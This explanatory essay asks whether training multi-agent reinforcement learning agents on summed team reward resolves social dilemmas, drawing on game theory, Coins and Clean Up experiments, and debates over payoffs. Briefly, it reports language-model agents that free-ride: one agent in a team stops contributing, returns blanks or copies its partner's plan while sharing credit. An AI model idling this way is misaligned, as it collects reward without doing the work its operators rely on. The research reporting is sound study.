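# Does shared reward solve social dilemmas between AI agents or only remove them?

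## Social dilemmas, team reward and the payoffs an agent is judged by

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better when all cooperate. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of villagers who log a shared forest. Each villager profits from every additional tree they cut, but if they all log freely, the forest degrades and everyone has less to cut. The same pattern appears when farmers give antibiotics to healthy livestock and so breed resistant bacteria, or when people download from a file-sharing network and never upload.

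Software agents can fall into social dilemmas too. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. If each agent learns only from its own reward, the group often ends up with the same outcome as the villagers. A simple remedy is to train every agent on the sum of all the agents' rewards.

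### The Prisoner's Dilemma, before and after summing

The standard example of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran an experiment with its payoff structure in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners soon afterwards. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 (the "temptation" payoff, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the "sucker's" payoff, S). Two cooperators get 3 each (the "reward", R), and two defectors get 1 each (the "punishment", P).

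| Row's move | Column's move | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Against a cooperating Column, Row earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Against a defecting Column, Row earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for Row whatever Column does, so it dominates cooperation. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

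Under shared reward, each player receives the total in the last column instead of its own payoff. If Column cooperates, Row gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy for both players. Using the mean instead of the total would halve these numbers without changing their order.

This result depends on the payoff values. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires only that T > R > P > S, but for cooperation to dominate after summing, 2R must also exceed T + S, and T + S must exceed 2P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats close variants of these two inequalities as separate conditions, which a Prisoner's Dilemma may or may not meet. Some papers, including *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), make the condition on 2R part of the definition of a social dilemma.

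Suppose the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 5. The sums would then be 6 for mutual cooperation, 7 when exactly one player defects and 2 for mutual defection, so the team would do best if one player exploited the other. If the payoffs were instead 5 for temptation, 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, the sums would be 8, 5 and 6. Mutual cooperation then has the highest total, so summing removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator. It still leaves a coordination problem, because a pair can get stuck at mutual defection, where a player who switches alone lowers the total from 6 to 5.

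### From single moves to learned policies

Real tasks seldom consist of one choice between two labelled moves, so researchers model longer interactions as Markov games. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game as having a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. A policy is an agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in every state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network to increase the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

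Du and colleagues sort these games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a fully cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function. In a competitive game, their rewards sum to zero. In a mixed-motive game, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive games.

An agent's original payoff is the reward the game gives it before any designer alters that reward. Own-reward training trains each agent only on its own original payoff and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Team reward is a training signal that gives every agent the sum, or the mean, of all the agents' original payoffs. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SocialJax*, a suite of test games for social dilemmas, as a single signal that all agents share, typically the total payoff. In a two-player game with reward functions R₁ and R₂, summing gives each agent a reward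 of R₁ + R₂ at every step. Team reward does not change the board, the moves or the consequences of each move.

Whether agents are trained on team reward or on their own rewards, they usually learn by self-play, against copies of themselves or against the agents training beside them. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that self-play on team reward is equivalent to training a single "super-agent" that controls both players and maximizes one reward. The usual convergence guarantees for a single learner then apply, whereas self-play on own rewards may never converge.

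Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a game with one common payoff reduces to a single decision problem for a central planner who picks everyone's actions together, but not for agents that learn independently. If two joint plans tie for best, one agent may carry out its half of one plan while its partner carries out half of the other. A shared reward also doesn't indicate whose action earned it. Du and colleagues call this problem, known as credit assignment, a main obstacle to learning in teams.

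### Defining a social dilemma without labelled moves

A social dilemma in a Markov game has to be defined over whole policies, because the same action, such as a step to the left, may be generous in one state and greedy in another. Lerer and Peysakhovich write Vⁱ(s, π₁, π₂) for the total discounted reward that player i can expect from state s when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. A pair of policies is cooperative if it maximises V¹ + V². A policy is a best response to a co-player's policy if no other policy earns more against it, and two policies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other.

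A social dilemma, in their definition, is a game in which no pair of cooperative policies forms an equilibrium. If one player commits to always cooperating, its partner can earn more at that player's expense. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, 6, but either player can raise its own payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

The definition does not rule out lasting cooperation between self-interested players. Lerer and Peysakhovich mention Grim Trigger, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates until the partner first defects and then always defects. Two Grim Trigger players earn exactly what two unconditional cooperators earn, and neither gains by defecting if the game is likely to go on long enough. Their policies are still not cooperative under the definition, because they prescribe defection in states that never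 arise while both players cooperate. Such policies are a form of conditional cooperation, in which a player cooperates only as long as its partner does, and they need some memory of what the partner did.

For groups larger than two, many researchers use a looser definition of a social dilemma from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). It sorts policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compares their average payoffs as the number of cooperators changes. An agent must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it alone cooperates. There must also be at least one of two motives to defect: "greed", where an agent gains by defecting when many others cooperate, or "fear", where it gains by defecting when few do.

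Fear alone satisfies the definition, so it includes the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together and a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a Stag Hunt, and the game is not a social dilemma under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition. Evidence that team reward helps agents in a Stag Hunt is therefore about coordination and does not bear on cases where an agent profits by betraying a cooperator.

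### Training reward, original payoff and the owner's interest

Much of the disagreement over team reward comes from running together three quantities that can differ for one and the same agent.

An agent's training reward is the number that its learning algorithm is designed to increase, and designers can choose it freely. Hughes and colleagues distinguish between the environment's extrinsic reward and the "subjective reward" that the agent learns from. In their experiments, the subjective reward includes a penalty for earning more or less than the other agents. Team reward is another choice of training reward.

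An agent's original payoff is its own score in the unaltered game. Researchers commonly judge agents by this score, whatever reward they used in training. For example, Lerer and Peysakhovich score each agent by its own point total, including agents trained on the sum of both players' points.

An agent's owner is the person or organisation whose interests it should serve (economists say "principal"). *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the owner's interests from the agent's reward by giving two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one for the agents and one for their owners. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. Each car's objective assigns 6 to the motorway and 2 to the beachfront. If both cars take the same road, congestion subtracts 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The motorway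 is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although splitting up would have given them an average of 4. A passenger may still prefer the scenic beachfront road, even though the car's objective favours the motorway.

Sourbut and colleagues call a mismatch between a car and its passenger a control problem, and traffic congestion a cooperation problem. Solving one doesn't necessarily solve the other. They show that even when every agent serves its owner perfectly, the owners' losses in a game's only equilibrium can be arbitrarily large.

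In the 5-3-1-0 game, team reward can give an agent a high training reward and a low original payoff. When two team-trained agents (agents trained on team reward) meet, both cooperate, and each has a training reward of 6 and an original payoff of 3. If one of them instead meets a defector, an agent that takes the selfish action whatever others do, it still cooperates, because cooperating gives a total of 5 and defecting gives a total of 2. Its training reward is then 5, close to the maximum, but its original payoff is 0, the lowest in the table. Whether this is a bad outcome depends on the owner. It is tolerable for a company that runs both agents and cares about the total, but it is the worst possible result for an owner who has only the cooperating agent and cares only about its score. Most experiments assume that the original payoff represents the owner's interest, which is reasonable for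 a game with points.

### Two test games: Coins and Clean Up

Two games recur in the experiments. One is Coins, which Guo and colleagues trace to Lerer and Peysakhovich. Two players, each with their own colour, move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five board and collect coins by moving onto them. When the board has no coins, a new one appears with probability 0.1 per step, in a random place and in one of the two colours. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. The game has a small chance of ending after every step, which Lerer and Peysakhovich set so that training games last about 500 steps on average.

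A coin of one's own colour thus adds 1 to the joint total, and a coin of the other's colour takes 1 away. For a player that counts only its own points, every coin is worth 1 whatever its colour. If two equally quick players take every coin they can, half the coins they collect are the other's colour, so their joint total averages zero per coin. If each takes only its own colour, the total is 1 per coin. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's self-play, players trained on their own reward took all coins, while players trained on team reward took only their own colour.

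In Clean Up, a game from Hughes and colleagues, five agents move about a grid that contains an apple field and, some distance away, a river. Each apple gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. Waste builds up in the river, and the apples' growth rate falls linearly as it does, reaching zero at a certain level of waste. Every episode begins just beyond that level, so no one earns anything until some agent cleans the river. An agent has to leave the apples to clean, and any agent in the field can pick the new ones that grow. Each agent sees only the part of the grid around it. In the original version, agents can also fine one another with a beam.

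A clean river is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including those who did nothing to provide it. Waste keeps accumulating, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), which uses Clean Up to study human cooperation, notes that one individual would need a long time to clean the river alone. In the version that Guo and colleagues built, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, and once enough do, an agent that stays in the field earns more than one that cleans. The game is still used to test frontier models. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which includes a variant of it, agents cleaned actively at first and then free-rode more and more over successive trials.

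In Coins, an agent defects by doing something that immediately makes one identifiable partner lose 2 points. In Clean Up, an agent defects by failing to act, which harms the whole group, and the harm takes time to show.

Under team reward, both agents receive the sum of their payoffs. Neither can gain by deviating from a pair of policies that maximises that sum, so any such pair is an equilibrium. By Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition, the game on which the agents train is therefore not a social dilemma, whatever the original game was. But each agent still collects its original payoffs when it later meets a co-player that trained on a different reward. This leaves open whether summing rewards solves the original problem or replaces it with another.

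## The case that team reward is a real solution

The simplest defence of team reward applies when all the agents have the same owner. Suppose a company runs a fleet of warehouse robots and scores each robot on its own deliveries. Robots that learn from those scores may block one another's aisles or compete for the nearest parcels, so the fleet delivers less than it could. The company chose the separate scores and does not care which robot delivers a parcel, so it can score every robot on the fleet's total instead.

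### When one designer controls every agent

The warehouse robots have a single owner, as do one company's software agents, so conflicts between them don't reflect conflicts between owners. Someone who owns both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cares only about the sum of their payoffs, so it doesn't matter to the owner which agent gets the 5 when one of them defects. Training both agents on that sum rewards them for what the owner wanted all along.

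Summing rewards also lets the designer train the whole team as one "super-agent". Du and colleagues explain that agents with the same reward function also share the same Q-function, which gives the total future reward to expect from an action in a given state. The designer can then use a single-agent method such as Q-learning, treating each combination of the agents' actions as one action by the team. Q-learning keeps an estimate of this total for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next state. If there are finitely many states and actions and the designer chooses suitable step sizes, the estimates converge to the true values. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimates for the team's four joint actions settle at 6, 5, 5 and 2, and the team picks mutual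 cooperation, which has the highest estimate.

Obtaining the guarantee takes far more computation in large teams, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots with five moves each have almost ten million joint actions. Designers can instead let each agent learn its own policy from the shared reward, but they then lose the guarantee, because each agent's surroundings change as its teammates learn.

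This looser arrangement can still work. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to act as an organisation of agents. One copy of the model acts as chief executive, hires up to eight other copies as specialists, and coordinates with them through a message board and shared files. Apart from small penalties, such as those for faulty tool calls, everything the agents write receives the same credit for the organisation's total reward. The training does not estimate what each agent contributed.

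Over 200 training steps, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks outside its training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%. On a set of olympiad proof problems, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight specialists, though organisations did not help on coding benchmarks. Much of the gain came from extra computation, since a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of it, but the organisation reached similar scores about three times sooner. The method needed large batches of training runs because the shared reward signal is noisy, and Zarov and colleagues are unsure that it would scale to hundreds of agents. Their tasks also gave the agents no conflicting payoffs, so the results support team reward as a way to train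 a team but are little evidence about social dilemmas.

A common practical objection is that the credit-assignment problem lets an agent collect reward while doing very little. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this in pairs of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems together. One agent plans, the other carries out the steps, and both receive the same credit for the final answer. During training, the second agent's influence on the solution fell almost to zero, and it often returned blanks or copied the plan. The pair averaged 52.0% on seven benchmarks, while a single agent trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1%. Part of the cause was a term in the training formula that favoured conversations with fewer turns. Zhang and colleagues removed it, rewarded steps that influenced later ones, and let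 the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. These changes raised the pair's average to 58.4%. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards) reports a related failure in a game where two agents must share one key to earn a collective reward. Neither can see the other leave the key behind, and standard team-learning algorithms earned the collective reward less often than agents that moved at random. That game also pays individual rewards, so the failure comes more from credit assignment than from idling. A designer who controls every agent can often reduce such problems without giving up the team objective. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that individual rewards can always be summed but cannot be recovered from the sum, and its method uses them to assign credit while still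 maximising the total.

### When a designer controls only one agent

Team reward can also benefit a designer who controls only one agent and cares only about that agent's original payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, show this for the Stag Hunt. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt the stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

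| Row's move | Column's move | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that Column hunts the stag. If Row counts only its own payoff, it expects 4p from the stag and 3 from the hare, so it hunts the stag only if p is at least 3/4. If Row counts the sum of both payoffs, it expects 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p from the stag and 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p from the hare. The stag is then at least as good if p is at least 3/8, which is half the previous threshold.

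Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a general version. They write h for each player's payoff when both hunt, g for a lone hunter's payoff, c for the payoff of a player who takes the safe option while the other hunts, and m for each player's payoff when both take the safe option. A game is a generalised Stag Hunt if h > c ≥ m > g. A prosocial agent maximises (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 1/2 gives both payoffs equal weight, which amounts to team reward. The agent hunts if it believes that its partner will hunt with a probability of at least

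p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

The terms m − g and c − g and the denominator are all positive, so the threshold falls as α rises. Mutual hunting is an equilibrium for every α because it gives both players their highest payoff. Outcomes in which only one player hunts are never equilibria. If the players start with beliefs about each other and revise them after every round, a lower threshold means they end up hunting together from a wider range of starting beliefs. According to the theorem, this range grows with either player's α, and mutual hunting becomes the only stable outcome once one player's α is high enough.

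The required level is α = (m − g)/(c − g). In the example it is 1, so an agent would have to ignore its own payoff entirely before it would hunt regardless of what it expected its partner to do. In this game, team reward lowers how confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt, but the agent still needs some confidence. If two players who both take the safe option got only 1 each, the required level would be 1/3, and a team-trained agent would always hunt.

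In a short simulation, one team-trained agent can change the outcome for both players. Suppose each player in the original example starts with a belief of 0.7 that the other will hunt, and after every round moves that belief a tenth of the way towards 1 if the other hunted or towards 0 if it didn't. Two selfish players start below their threshold of 0.75, so they take hares, grow less confident in each other and earn 3 every round. If one player is team-trained, it hunts from the start. Its partner takes hares for two rounds while its belief rises to 0.73 and then 0.757, and joins the hunt in the third. The team-trained agent earns 0 instead of 3 in the first two rounds and 4 instead of 3 afterwards, so its owner comes out ahead after seven rounds of joint hunting. With starting beliefs of 0.5, however, the team-trained agent stops hunting after three rounds, before its partner is confident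 enough to join, and both keep taking hares.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also ran experiments with agents that learned by trial and error. In a two-player Stag Hunt where each agent got a reward of 2 for a joint hunt and 1 for the safe option, they varied the lone hunter's loss. Making one agent prosocial raised the rate of joint hunting almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed it. In groups of five, a single prosocial agent greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt if it was at the centre and the other four played only with it, but it had little effect when everyone played with everyone. In a game where the lowest individual effort determined the group's success, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

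The researchers also tested games in which agents had to learn whole policies with neural networks. In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it ripens, when picking it gives both agents 2 points. Making one agent prosocial raised that agent's own payoff, because random early play often leaves plants to ripen, and a partner easily learns to wait once the other agent does. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent, making one agent prosocial made little difference. An agent exploring at random usually meets the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it before its partner can learn to help. Two prosocial agents did better, since each also had a reason to protect the other. Prosocial preferences also improved results in a cooperative version of the video game Pong, where a player who drops the ball makes the other lose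 more the longer the rally has lasted.

These gains depend on a partner that is still learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that selfish play is better against a partner that does not adapt enough. For example, an agent that always hunts the stag earns nothing if its partner always hunts hares.

Results from Zarov and colleagues suggest that team reward on other tasks does not necessarily produce the same willingness to hunt. They tested their model on an eight-agent Stag Hunt that was not in its training set. At least six agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed. The share that chose it fell from 98% to 56% over training, and references to the safety of the guaranteed payoff became more common in the model's reasoning. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on single-agent reward, so the shared reward may not have caused the drop. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents,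 by contrast, received their partner's payoff as part of their reward in the Stag Hunt itself.

### Why the result does not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Stag Hunt, an agent whose partner hunts gets a higher reward from hunting (h) than from not hunting (c). Once a prosocial agent hunts reliably, a selfish partner that is learning therefore has a reason to hunt too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish partner has the opposite incentive, because defecting against a cooperator yields 5 and cooperating yields only 3.

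Greater confidence that the co-player will cooperate even strengthens the temptation to defect. If p is now the probability that the co-player cooperates, a selfish agent expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting, so defecting earns it 1 + p more. A partner that learns from its own reward therefore learns to defect, and a team-trained agent facing it earns 0, whereas a selfish agent in its place would have earned 1.

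Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this limit, warning that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. They suggest considering conditional cooperation when a game is not a Stag Hunt. Their result is good evidence that changing one agent's reward can solve a coordination problem and benefit that agent's owner. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, team reward leaves both players better off than mutual defection only if the co-player also cooperates. A designer who controls both agents can arrange this, and team-trained agents do cooperate with one another in Coins and Clean Up, but an agent that meets strangers needs them to have their own reasons to cooperate.

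### Caring about others in people and in agents

Parents and schools teach children to care about others, and adults often pass up a gain that would hurt someone else. Few people would deny that this is cooperation, even though upbringing changed what those adults wanted. Defenders of team reward can argue that an agent also cooperates when it acts out of concern for others, even though a designer put that concern there.

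McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested how people respond to agents with this kind of concern. They trained agents by self-play in Coins. Selfish agents sought only their own reward, while prosocial agents sought an equal balance between their own reward and their co-player's, which is close to team reward but not identical. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, the prosocial agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone and the selfish ones did not. McKee and colleagues also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves, to separate people's judgements of its intentions from their judgements of its skill.

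In the first study, 101 participants played twelve one-minute games with the four agents and earned 10 cents per point. After each game they rated the agent's warmth and competence, and after every second game they said which of the last two agents they preferred. They rated the two prosocial agents as much warmer than the two selfish ones and preferred either prosocial agent to either selfish agent. Warmth and competence ratings together explained about 44% of the variation in preferences, compared with 36% for the participants' own scores. Participants tended to prefer the agent that they rated as less competent. The results followed the same pattern in a second study of 99 participants, in which the researchers added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points.

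In the third study, each of 301 participants played one game with an agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Each additional unit of rated warmth roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent (an odds ratio of 2.10), while rated competence had no clear effect. Money may explain some of this, because a prosocial agent that leaves a participant's coins alone also earns the participant more. But warmth still predicted the choice after the researchers accounted for the participant's score, which suggests that people were responding to more than their earnings.

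Participants' comments both support and weaken the comparison with people. One participant wrote of a prosocial agent that "it made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Another admitted to stealing an agent's coins "because it was easy" and felt bad afterwards. People who met the selfish agents described anger and frustration. Guilt can protect a generous agent from some human partners, but it did not stop everyone from exploiting one. A software agent trained only on its own reward has no comparable restraint.

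If people can choose their partners, an owner could still have a selfish reason to deploy a prosocial agent. If people return to agents that treat them well and avoid those that do not, a generous agent gets more chances to cooperate. McKee and colleagues treat the choice to play again as a stand-in for adopting an AI system. Their third study ended after one further game, too soon to show whether the gains from repeat partners make up for the points a generous agent loses to those who exploit it.

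## The objection that summing rewards replaces the game

A participant in McKee and colleagues' experiments took an agent's coins and felt bad afterwards, so that participant cared about more than points. Many game theorists would say the points were therefore not the participant's real payoffs, because they use "payoff" to cover everything that matters to a player, including guilt and concern for others. A player who values the other's gains as highly as their own is then playing a different game from the one the points describe, and that game may not be a social dilemma.

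Critics also make this argument against team reward for artificial agents. They say that a designer who sums the rewards has replaced the Prisoner's Dilemma with a game in which cooperating is easy, and so has not shown how to cooperate in the original.

### Payoffs that include every motive

Binmore (2007) explains this usage in *The Origins of Fair Play*. Payoffs are utilities, numbers that an economist assigns to outcomes so that a player's choices look like attempts to get the highest number on average. Economists can do this for any consistent behaviour, whatever its motive, so the numbers do not imply selfishness.

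Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes Binmore's recipe for assigning payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The modeller first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to cooperate. If he would defect, the modeller writes a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating. The modeller then fills in the other two payoffs by asking what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to defect. Adam can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if he would defect in both cases. If he cares enough about Eve to cooperate when he knows that she will, cooperating gets the higher payoff and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

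A consistent player therefore never cooperates in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and anyone who seems to is playing a different game. Binmore sees no paradox in this, and compares looking for one to asking why strong swimmers drown with their feet encased in concrete. He thinks the game is as unfavorable to cooperation as a game can be, and that humans would not have evolved as social animals if their lives had had its structure.

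Lehtinen accepts that an analyst should put every motive into the payoffs while building the model and then leave the payoffs alone while working out what the players will do. But Lehtinen rejects the further claim that a player's choices define the payoffs. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma chooses between two moves, not among the four outcomes. Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew Eve's move, which replaces the game with a one-person decision. If such imagined choices count, one could just as well ask the players to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and they would choose cooperation.

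In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) also denies that behaviour defines preferences. He describes them as "total subjective comparative evaluations", states of mind that combine with beliefs to explain choices. Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, although neither chooses the other's move.

The objection to team reward still holds despite this criticism, because it relies only on the rule that payoffs include every motive. The criticism does matter for studying artificial agents. Two team-trained agents may cooperate throughout a game, but so may two Grim Trigger players that each want only their own points, so watching either pair doesn't show what its members care about. Pairing one of them with a partner that defects would be more informative.

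### A Prisoner's Dilemma without concern for the other player

Most people who imagine being one of the two prisoners care a little about the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, on the site Read the Sequences, that this makes the usual story a poor illustration of the dilemma. Listeners look for ways to reach mutual cooperation because it seems fair, and they can't stop caring when the storyteller asks them to. For such a person, cooperating with a cooperator may be better than exploiting one, whatever the prison sentences or dollar amounts.

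Yudkowsky therefore pairs humanity with a machine that values only paperclips. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure, and the machine can use the same substance to make paperclips. The two sides have never met and will never meet again, but they must work together to produce it. At the end, each side can try to seize a larger share, but doing so destroys some of the substance.

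| Humanity's move | Machine's move | Lives saved | Paperclips gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 billion | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 billion | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 billion | 1 |

Most people would rather save the extra billion lives than give the machine two paperclips, and the machine feels no pain or betrayal that might make them hesitate. Both sides still do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, but concern for the other player cannot lead them to cooperate, because neither side has any.

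Binmore concludes that rational players must defect, but Yudkowsky thinks two agents can sometimes rationally cooperate in a single round, if each will cooperate when it expects the other to do the same. He insists, however, that any argument for cooperation has to work for players who would really prefer to exploit each other. Team reward offers no such argument, because it removes that preference.

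Summing the rewards in this example also requires an exchange rate between lives and paperclips. If one paperclip counts as one life, the total is highest when humanity takes everything. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total only if a paperclip is worth between half a billion and two billion lives. Few people would accept any rate in that range, but the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma without any exchange rate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma compare each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs.

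In Hausman's version of the game, the choice of scale changes which outcome has the highest total. His numbers only rank each player's outcomes from 1 to 4, so he can replace one player's 4 with 12, the other's 4 with 12,468 and both 1s with −36 without changing the game. Mutual cooperation has the highest total before the replacement, but afterwards the total is highest when the player with the 12,468 exploits the other. Games such as Coins avoid this problem because both players score in the same points, and a single owner can avoid it by deciding what each agent's points are worth. In other cases, someone has to choose how much each agent's reward counts before there is a team reward to train on.

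### Given payoffs and effective payoffs

Social psychologists have long used separate names for the two sets of payoffs. In *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguish "given" payoffs, which reflect each person's direct self-interest, from "effective" payoffs, which people act on after considering other things, such as what happens to their partner. Two friends may have an easy choice under their effective payoffs even though their given payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Experimental economists draw a similar distinction. *Cooperation without Reputation* discusses the possibility that some players cooperate in laboratory Prisoner's Dilemmas because they are altruists, whose true payoffs differ from the ones they are given.

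In these terms, team reward turns given payoffs into effective ones. Its defenders, who compare it to a moral upbringing, are thinking of the given payoffs, under which the friends had a conflict and overcame it. Critics can reply that the friends faced no dilemma once their concern for each other was counted. Both sides agree on the two payoff tables and on what the friends will do. So far, they disagree only about which table to call "the game".

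A related factual dispute is about how much human cooperation comes from changed payoffs. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, but doubts that concern for others explains much more than that. Somewhat more than half of participants cooperate the first time they play a laboratory Prisoner's Dilemma. But two independent surveys of related public goods experiments found that 90% of participants ended up contributing nothing. Binmore argues that newcomers follow habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again and can expect punishment if they cheat, and drop these habits as they learn that the laboratory game is different.

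One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public goods game among the Orma, an East African people. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for projects such as schools. The Orma contributed generously, although the experiment, unlike the real collections, had no punishment for those who gave nothing. Ensminger suggests that the game's resemblance to harambee may have prompted their generosity.

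Binmore also warns that an economist can fit a utility function to almost any behaviour by adding enough parameters, so a fitted concern for others explains little unless it also predicts what people will do in new games. He knows of no case where it has, but economists on the other side of this dispute, such as Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, claim to have made such predictions. If Binmore is right, much apparent human altruism is really conditional cooperation, which weakens the comparison between people and team-trained agents. His doubts do not apply to the agents' own rewards, because a designer specifies those rather than inferring them from behaviour.

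### Four criteria for solving a social dilemma

The dispute is no longer only about words once we measure the agent's success in the original payoffs and it has to play with partners its designer did not choose, because its score then determines whether it has solved the dilemma.

Lerer and Peysakhovich use a test of this kind. They train an agent in advance and then have it play one long game with an unknown partner. Their standard comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in particular from tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. An agent solves a social dilemma, in their sense, if it shares four properties of tit-for-tat:

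- It begins by cooperating, and so does well with partners that are willing to cooperate.
- It resists exploitation by defectors.
- It forgives, so that an accidental defection does not end cooperation for good.
- It gives its partner a reason to cooperate, by behaving in a way that is simple to understand and makes cheating unprofitable.

An agent that always cooperates meets the first criterion. It also meets the third, in the sense that it never stops cooperating and so has no cooperation to restore after a mistake. It fails the second, because it keeps cooperating with a partner that takes advantage of it. It also fails the fourth, because although its behaviour is simple to understand, it teaches the partner that it can gain by cheating.

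Lerer and Peysakhovich measured this in Coins. They compared team-trained agents with own-reward agents and averaged each pairing over 1,000 games.

| Measure in Coins | Team-trained agent | Own-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score when paired with its own type | 68 | 2 |
| Score against an own-reward agent, compared with an own-reward agent's score there | −58 | 0 |
| What a partner gains by cooperating with it instead of defecting | −41 | −58 |

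Neither kind of agent rewards a cooperative partner. A partner loses 41 points by cooperating with the team-trained agent and 58 by cooperating with the own-reward agent. The same pattern appeared in a version of the video game Pong where a player gains 1 for scoring a point and the opponent loses 2. Team-trained agents hit the ball gently back and forth and averaged −1 with each other, but against an own-reward agent they did 18 points worse than another own-reward agent would have.

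The Coins figures also show why people can disagree about the same match. When a team-trained agent played an own-reward agent, the team-trained agent scored about −56 points and the other about 109. Their total was 53, whereas two own-reward agents together scored only 4. Replacing one own-reward agent with a team-trained one therefore gains 49 points for someone who owns both agents, but loses 58 for someone who owns only the replaced agent.

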